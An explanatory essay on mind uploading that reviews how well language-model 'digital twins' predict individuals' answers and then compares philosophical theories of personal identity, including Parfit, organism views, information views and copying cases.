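The twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation through these particular responses on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4 points on the 29 other questions, even though people's answers to those showed nearly as much lasting individual difference. A record that includes someone's politics probably helps a good deal in predicting their view of a new policy, but it may be almost no help on subjects the questions never touched.

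The twins fall short partly because the language models don't make full use of the record. In Twin-2K-500, a simple statistical method trained on how other people's records related to their answers explained 15.35% of the variation around the averages, while the language model explained 5.28%. Better methods could therefore improve the twins considerably without new facts about the person. But most of the lasting differences would remain unexplained, and the statistical method needs other people's answers to each question, which wouldn't exist for a question about life as an upload.

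Further training on human answers hasn't solved the problem. It made the spread of answers more realistic in one dataset, but in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could check individual responses, the retrained models predicted them less well than before. In a collection of 210 social science experiments, one retrained model explained 7.57% of the individual variation in the studies it had trained on but only 0.73% in studies it hadn't, where an ordinary model without that training explained 1.77%. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur, a language model trained to predict human behaviour, did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, though the question format may partly explain this.

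Giving a model more of the person's writing doesn't reliably help either. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. Errors were largest for people with very high or very low scores, because the models often placed them near the middle. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but newer models aren't always better. In the data from the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro told people apart less well than GPT-4.1 did.

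None of this tests Wyeth's plan to train a model from scratch on years of brain recordings. He warned a commenter who was building copies from long prompts that they were unlikely to generalise properly, and the twin studies mostly support his warning. A model trained on brain recordings might do far better, but there is no comparable evidence about one yet.

### Situations the person never faced

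A new question is a mild kind of novelty. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) observes that existing tests mainly measure how well twins predict answers that researchers have held back. Those answers come from the same sort of life, and often the same sort of survey, as the answers used to build the twin. Even small changes can go beyond what a method has been shown to handle. The method in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) worked for new people and new products in a task about prices, but the evidence didn't extend to other topics or kinds of question.

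The tests also consist mostly of separate questions, so a twin's bad answer to one doesn't affect which question comes next. An upload's mistake, such as insulting a friend, would affect the situations it faced afterwards. The studies therefore hardly measure the compounding errors that the T² bound describes. They also don't require a twin to learn anything over the years, as an upload would have to, or to resist the temptations of power.

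Researchers could run a better test by building twins of people who are about to emigrate, telling the twins each month what has happened to their originals, and asking both the same questions two years later. If each twin's priorities changed as its original's did, the twins would have captured something of how those people change. They would have captured much less if they kept their old answers or shifted towards those of the average migrant. Virtual reality could extend the comparison a little further, for example by giving the person a strange body for a few weeks. But no living person can spend a century at a thousand times normal speed or wake up as one of ten copies, so in those cases researchers could only compare the twin's behaviour with the original's prediction of what they would do.

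## Changed values and copied minds: when is the result still the same person?

The distribution-shift argument concludes that we cannot expect a person's values to survive uploading, and that we cannot expect the person to survive either. The evidence from brain models, patients, migrants and digital twins bears on whether values survive. Judging whether the person survives also requires a theory of personal identity, an account of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

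Being the same person, in this sense, is different from being very similar. Identical twins may be hard to tell apart, but they are two people. A woman of eighty is the same person she was as a girl, though she may have little in common with that girl. So an upload might be you but have values you would despise, or it might be someone else who has all your values.

### What families notice when a mind changes

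Dementia can greatly change a mind within a few years. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses or partners, who were close to someone with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease (114 patients) is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) can make people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. ALS (58 patients) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

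The respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on each of 64 traits. The researchers compared changes in the 15 traits that other volunteers had judged most closely related to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, with changes in the 15 judged least related to it, such as curiosity and humour. The respondents also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. The table shows average answers to two of these questions, along with ratings of how badly the illness had affected daily life.

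| Disease | Same person underneath (1 to 5) | Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | Daily life impaired (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 4.22 | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.81 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 2.99 | 2.30 | 3.92 |

Daily life had suffered about equally in all three groups, so more severe illness alone doesn't explain why the patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed like different people.

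Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when the others were held fixed. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73-standard-deviation increase in how much the patient seemed like a different person. The figure for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in the less moral traits had no measurable effect.

The finding about memory is less secure than the finding about morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was again the only significant predictor (the paper gives its coefficient as 0.56 in one place and 0.52 in another). But the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28 (p = 0.097), and a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

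The study measured other people's judgements about the patients' identity, and those judgements may be wrong. Each respondent rated both the patient's morals and identity, so someone who felt hurt or estranged may have rated both harshly. Patients may also see themselves differently, as the locked-in patients did when they reported more continuity than healthy professionals expected.

Such judgements also seem to depend on whether the observer likes the change. In an experiment that Kevin Tobia published in 2015, people read about a man whose character changed after a brain injury. They were more inclined to think he was no longer the same man if he had gone from kind to cruel than the reverse. If identity depended only on how much a person's morals had changed, the direction wouldn't matter.

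The dementia study is still a fair guide to how friends would treat an upload. They would probably accept a forgetful upload that had kept its kindness as the same person more readily than one that had kept its memories but no longer cared about anyone. Whether they would be right depends on what personal identity is.

### Connectedness, continuity and the Russian landowner

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) compares a person's survival to a nation's. After the Norman Conquest, some of what had made England one nation continued and some didn't. Someone who knows what continued and what didn't has nothing further to discover by asking whether the old nation "really" survived. On this view, the important features of personal identity are the psychological links between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the later act, and between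 different expressions of a lasting character trait.

Connectedness is Parfit's term for having these direct links, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of such links. An example from Thomas Reid in 1785 shows why the difference matters. An old general remembers what he did as a young officer, and the officer remembered a beating he got as a boy. The general has forgotten the beating, so no direct memory links him to that day, but a chain of memories through the officer still connects him to the boy.

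A long-lived upload could be in the general's position on a much larger scale. Suppose it keeps 98% of its links from each year to the next and loses the rest for good. After 300 years, its connectedness to the original person is 0.98^300, or about 0.002, even though the chain from year to year has never broken.

Parfit suggests that when connectedness has become weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. He imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him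 as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. A smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes may be an exception, since the friend can say that craving has clouded the smoker's judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly and has different values. If his wife still feels bound, that may be because the man trying to release her does not seem to be the man she made the promise to. Friends who hold a volunteer's written wishes from before a scan could face the same problem if the upload asked them to tear the papers up.

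This reasoning also creates a problem for the young socialist. If the landowner is somebody else, the socialist has given away another man's inheritance. Parfit finds it plausible that people can make promises only for their present selves. It would therefore be hard for a volunteer to claim that an upload with different values would be someone else and also claim the right to decide how that person lives.

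Parfit claims that his theory makes it more plausible to describe the landowner as a new person, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. The wife could also say that her husband has become a worse man, which assumes that he is still the same person.

### If a person is an organism, or a point of view

Other theories make values irrelevant to identity. According to one, each of us is a living human organism. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a hypothetical dying patient, C, who transfers his consciousness to an artificial system before his body is buried. If C is an organism, he has died, and the upload can't be him because it isn't an organism, even if it thinks and responds much as he did.

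This result doesn't depend on the new environment, since even an exact copy of C with all his values, living in a perfect simulation of his own home, wouldn't be C. An organism can also lose its values without dying. On this view, the Russian landowner is the same individual as the young socialist, and a woman with frontotemporal dementia who has stopped caring about her children is the same individual who once cared about them.

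The usual objection is that people seem to go where their minds go. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would probably expect to wake up in that body, even though most of your organism stayed behind. Practical Ethics notes that thinking of people as minds also explains why we might regard someone as dead once they have irreversibly lost consciousness, even if their heart is still beating.

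In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, the philosopher Gäb (2023) cares instead about whether any future experiences will be his. If a cable made your brain mirror his, so that you both saw the same flower and felt the same about it, Gäb says there would still be two experiences, yours and his. He calls whatever makes an experience his a "minimal self". He can imagine keeping it with a different body, different memories or a different character, so a change of values wouldn't threaten it.

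Nobody knows what a minimal self depends on, so Gäb thinks nobody can tell whether one would survive uploading. His upload would claim to be him whether or not he had survived. He would probably take the chance if he were dying, because he would have nothing to lose. That reasoning seems to overlook the risk that he would survive as an upload on a computer with a cruel owner, in which case he could have a great deal to lose.

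Gäb's view relies heavily on what he can imagine, which is weak evidence of what is possible. People can imagine water without hydrogen, for example, though it is impossible. But *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) gives a reason to take the general idea seriously. Before genetics, if a woman had had several recent partners, people might reasonably have thought that her child's father was simply whoever acted as the father and was treated as one. The science of DNA then revealed a further fact, which many people care about. A science of consciousness might likewise reveal a fact about identity that nobody can now describe, and uploads might lack whatever matters.

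### If a person is information

People who expect to survive uploading often think of a person as a pattern of information, which can move from a brain to a computer as a text can move from paper to a screen. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) agrees that uploading requires people to be such patterns, but thinks its supporters have missed the consequences of this view.

Goldwater argues that uploading works like a fax machine, which sends instructions for printing a second sheet rather than the sheet itself. On this view, uploading could move a person only if the person is the information rather than the thing that stores it. A novel would survive if every printed copy burned after someone had scanned one. A painting would not survive the loss of the original, because it is one particular object and even a perfect duplicate is a forgery. So uploading can preserve people only if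 they are like novels, in which case one person could have as many instances as a novel has copies.

Goldwater thinks this rules out most theories of identity as a basis for uploading, including psychological ones. Philosophers often speak of "transferring" memories to a new body. This could mean moving the brain that holds them, as one might post a letter, or reproducing their content, as one might fax it. A brain transplant does the first and uploading does the second, so even if a person would survive a transplant, they might not survive uploading.

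In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects the idea that we could be abstract things. He argues that an abstract type of person can't love anyone, any more than the number nine can, and that it would still exist after the universe was destroyed. Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies, and that the bodies that embody a person could do the loving. This answers the objection about love fairly well, but not the one about survival. If a dying woman is an abstract type, she can't cease to exist, so she doesn't need an upload to save her. Presumably she wants there to be a running instance of her, which is different from wanting to exist.

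Parfit also describes a possibility that Goldwater's choice between novels and paintings seems to leave out. In the legend, a phoenix burns to ashes and comes back, each time in a new body, but it is a single individual with one continuous history. A person could be like that, as long as there was never more than one successor at a time. Goldwater sets aside Parfit's arguments about what matters in survival, so he doesn't refute this.

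Someone who thinks a person is information must also decide how much of that information can change before the result is a different person. Goldwater points out that authors revise novels and composers rework symphonies. A novel is still the same novel after its commas are corrected, but it may not be if its plot and characters are replaced. If values are as central to a person as plot is to a novel, a strange environment could change them so much that the person no longer exists, even though the program is still running.

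### Replacing a brain slowly or all at once

Some people would refuse to have their brains scanned and copied but might agree to have each neuron replaced by an artificial one over several months. They expect to survive the gradual procedure but think the scan would kill them and create someone else. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this preference is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

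Wiley and Koene imagine a procedure in which tiny devices settle beside all the neurons, learn what each one does, and take over at the same instant. Scan-and-copy also replaces everything at once, but builds the new brain further away. They doubt that the distance could matter. Even a device right beside a neuron is about 10 to 100 microns from it, measured between their centres, so the neuron's function always moves to a new place. Over 86 billion neurons, these moves add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. If a person can survive that, it is hard to see why they could not survive having the new brain built a few metres away.

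The sudden takeover differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and Wiley and Koene doubt that this matters either. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and replacing it in one day means about a million. No particular speed seems to separate survival from death. Saying that the person partly survives at medium speeds doesn't help, because the resulting brain is the same at every speed. Wiley and Koene conclude that the person survives both procedures or neither, and they favour the view that the person survives both.

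David Chalmers had defended a similar argument about a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month. In Chalmers's view, Dave survives each operation, so he survives all hundred, and speeding up the process shouldn't change that. Goldwater replies that the gradual procedure isn't uploading. Someone who replaces a sheet of paper fibre by fibre hasn't faxed it, however fast they work, because this doesn't produce a second sheet.

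This reply also challenges Wiley and Koene's assumption that identical products must have the same status. Suppose restorers replace the paint on an old portrait bit by bit over a century, and a forger then makes a second canvas that matches it atom for atom. Only the restored one is the portrait, because of its history.

If distance and speed don't matter, Wiley and Koene can fairly ask what about the history does. One possible answer is that in gradual replacement, each new part works alongside older parts before those are replaced too, whereas a scan or a sudden takeover has no such overlap. Similarly, a club that replaces one member a year clearly continues, but it might not if strangers replaced all its members on the same day, though nobody could name the exact rate of turnover that would end it.

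Wiley and Koene anticipate comparisons with such vague cases and reply that everyone agrees a heap of sand differs from a single grain, but nobody has shown that the slow and sudden procedures lead to different outcomes for the person. So the dispute is about whether overlap matters in itself. Parfit would say it doesn't, since he thinks the psychological links matter whatever causes them.

Replacing the brain slowly is also different from changing the environment slowly. A woman whose neurons were replaced over ten years could start running at a thousand times human speed the day after the procedure ended, while a man scanned in one afternoon could live in a simulated village for decades. Gradual replacement might let the patient report problems while the procedure could still be stopped, but it would not prevent a distribution shift afterwards.

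### Two copies in two environments

If engineers can make one upload from a scan, they can make two. Kent describes copies that run in identical simulated worlds, cut off from outside, with the same list of random numbers wherever chance is needed. These copies would live exactly the same life. Kent asks whether running one good life a thousand times is worth a thousand times as much as running it once.

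Copies of the same mind would diverge in different environments. Suppose engineers scan a nurse, which destroys her brain, and make two exact copies. One goes on nursing at human speed in a simulated hospital. The other manages thousands of fast uploads for a company. After forty subjective years, the nurse still puts patients first, while the manager thinks mostly about output. The copies started out identical, so this difference comes from what happened to them afterward.

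Two copies of a woman's mind can't both be her, even on the first day, when both have all her values. Call the original woman O and the copies A and B. If A = O and B = O, then A = B. But A could stop running while B continued, so they can't be the same individual. At least one of them must therefore have O's values without being her.

It would be arbitrary to say that only A is the original woman, since B has an equal claim. Wiley and Koene prefer to say that a person can split into several descendants who all have an equal claim to the original's identity. This fits how the copies would feel, but it means either giving up the ordinary logic of "the same person" or using the phrase to mean something more like ancestry. Goldwater's defender of uploading holds that A and B could be two instances of one person, as two printed books can be copies of one novel.

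Practical Ethics raises the same puzzle about a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain and connect each to an artificial half, so that the patient's consciousness spread into the machine. They would then detach the artificial halves and join them to each other, leaving one digital mind and two separate biological ones. Similarly, when an early embryo splits into twins, neither twin is the embryo, yet nothing has died in the usual way. Practical Ethics suggests asking instead whether what mattered to the patient has continued.

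Parfit thinks that being replaced by a single replica is about as good as ordinary survival, and that having two successors is only slightly worse. His Branch-Line Case, which *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* discusses, makes this hard to accept. A scanner creates a man's replica on Mars but leaves the original alive on Earth with a damaged heart. The original will die within days, and the replica will take over his life. Most people in his place would presumably still be afraid, because they wouldn't expect to have any of the replica's experiences. Parfit thinks this fear depends on a false belief that identity involves a deep further fact.

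Divergence also affects the people who love the original. Bernard Williams, whom Parfit quotes, imagined many copies of a woman named Mary Smith. As copies of her, they would become "increasingly blurred or written over", but each would also become more of an individual. Parfit adds that love involves a shared history. If the nurse had a husband, both copies would remember the wedding, but after forty years only one might have lived with him. He could love that one without loving the other, even if testing their memories from before the scan couldn't distinguish them.

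On Parfit's theory, each copy's environment affects how closely it stays related to the original. A and B start out equally connected to her. Forty years later, A shares more of her intentions and character than B, so a debt or promise of hers might bind A more strongly.

### What people who preserve brains expect

These questions already matter to people planning for biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope that later technology can revive them, perhaps as uploads. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work in the field whether the best possible emulation would count as revival and let their experience continue. Of the 22 who replied, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, including 4 who mostly or fully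 expected that it would not, and one was unsure.

These 22 people are a highly selected group. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people they had found through professional networks and a biostasis conference. Many of the 22 have built careers on the hope of revival, and people who think an upload is only a copy have less reason to join the field. Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a replica elsewhere; 40.1% regarded this as death and 35.2% as survival. In a survey of people interested in cryonics, about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

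Asking successful uploads for their opinions wouldn't necessarily settle the question. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone who had doubted the procedure might be distressed to find itself running on a computer. Each would be repeating the original's opinion. The survey asked only about revival, so we don't know whether the respondents would give the same answer about an upload whose values had changed over three centuries.

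### When a loss of values would be a loss of identity

The theories give different answers about an exact copy and about what happens if it later loses most of its values.

| What makes someone the same person | An exact copy, just started | The copy later loses most of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Being the same organism | Not the person | Makes no difference |
| Having the same minimal self | Nobody knows | Makes no difference |
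| An unbroken psychological chain | The person, if there is only one copy | Ends the person only if the chain breaks |
| Strong direct psychological links | The person, if there is only one copy | May end the person, even if the change is slow |
| Being the same information | An instance of the person | May end the person if too much has changed |

Distribution shift therefore matters to identity only on theories that make identity depend on what is in a person's mind. Even on those theories, losing one's values may not make one a different person. The Russian landowner still has his memories, his wit and his taste in music, so he keeps many of his links to the young socialist. To conclude that he is someone else, one must give moral values much more weight than these other traits. The dementia study suggests that families do this, but Parfit's theory doesn't require it.

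Gradual change makes a difference if identity needs only an unbroken chain. If an upload woke one morning with new values, new plans and hardly any of its old memories, the chain would be broken, and a new person would arguably have taken over the program. If the same changes were spread over 300 years, with each day's memories and plans leading into the next, the chain would hold. But the direct links between the original mind and the final one would be just as weak in both cases, so someone who cares about those links should find the slow change no better. Slow change also doesn't guarantee approval, as the doctor who edited away her grief found.

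A theory that counts slow change as death also applies to biological humans. Wiley and Koene note that an eighty-year-old may have kept nothing of their childhood psychology, yet nobody thinks the child died. If three centuries of gradual change would end an upload, they would also end a biological human who lived that long, and seventy years may already partly end one. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has a reason to fear a very long life, whether uploaded or biological.

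If a psychological chain is enough for survival, a volunteer who just wants to go on living could therefore accept a lot of slow change. A volunteer who sees certain ideals as essential, as the young Russian did, has more reason to be careful about where the upload lives and what work it does.
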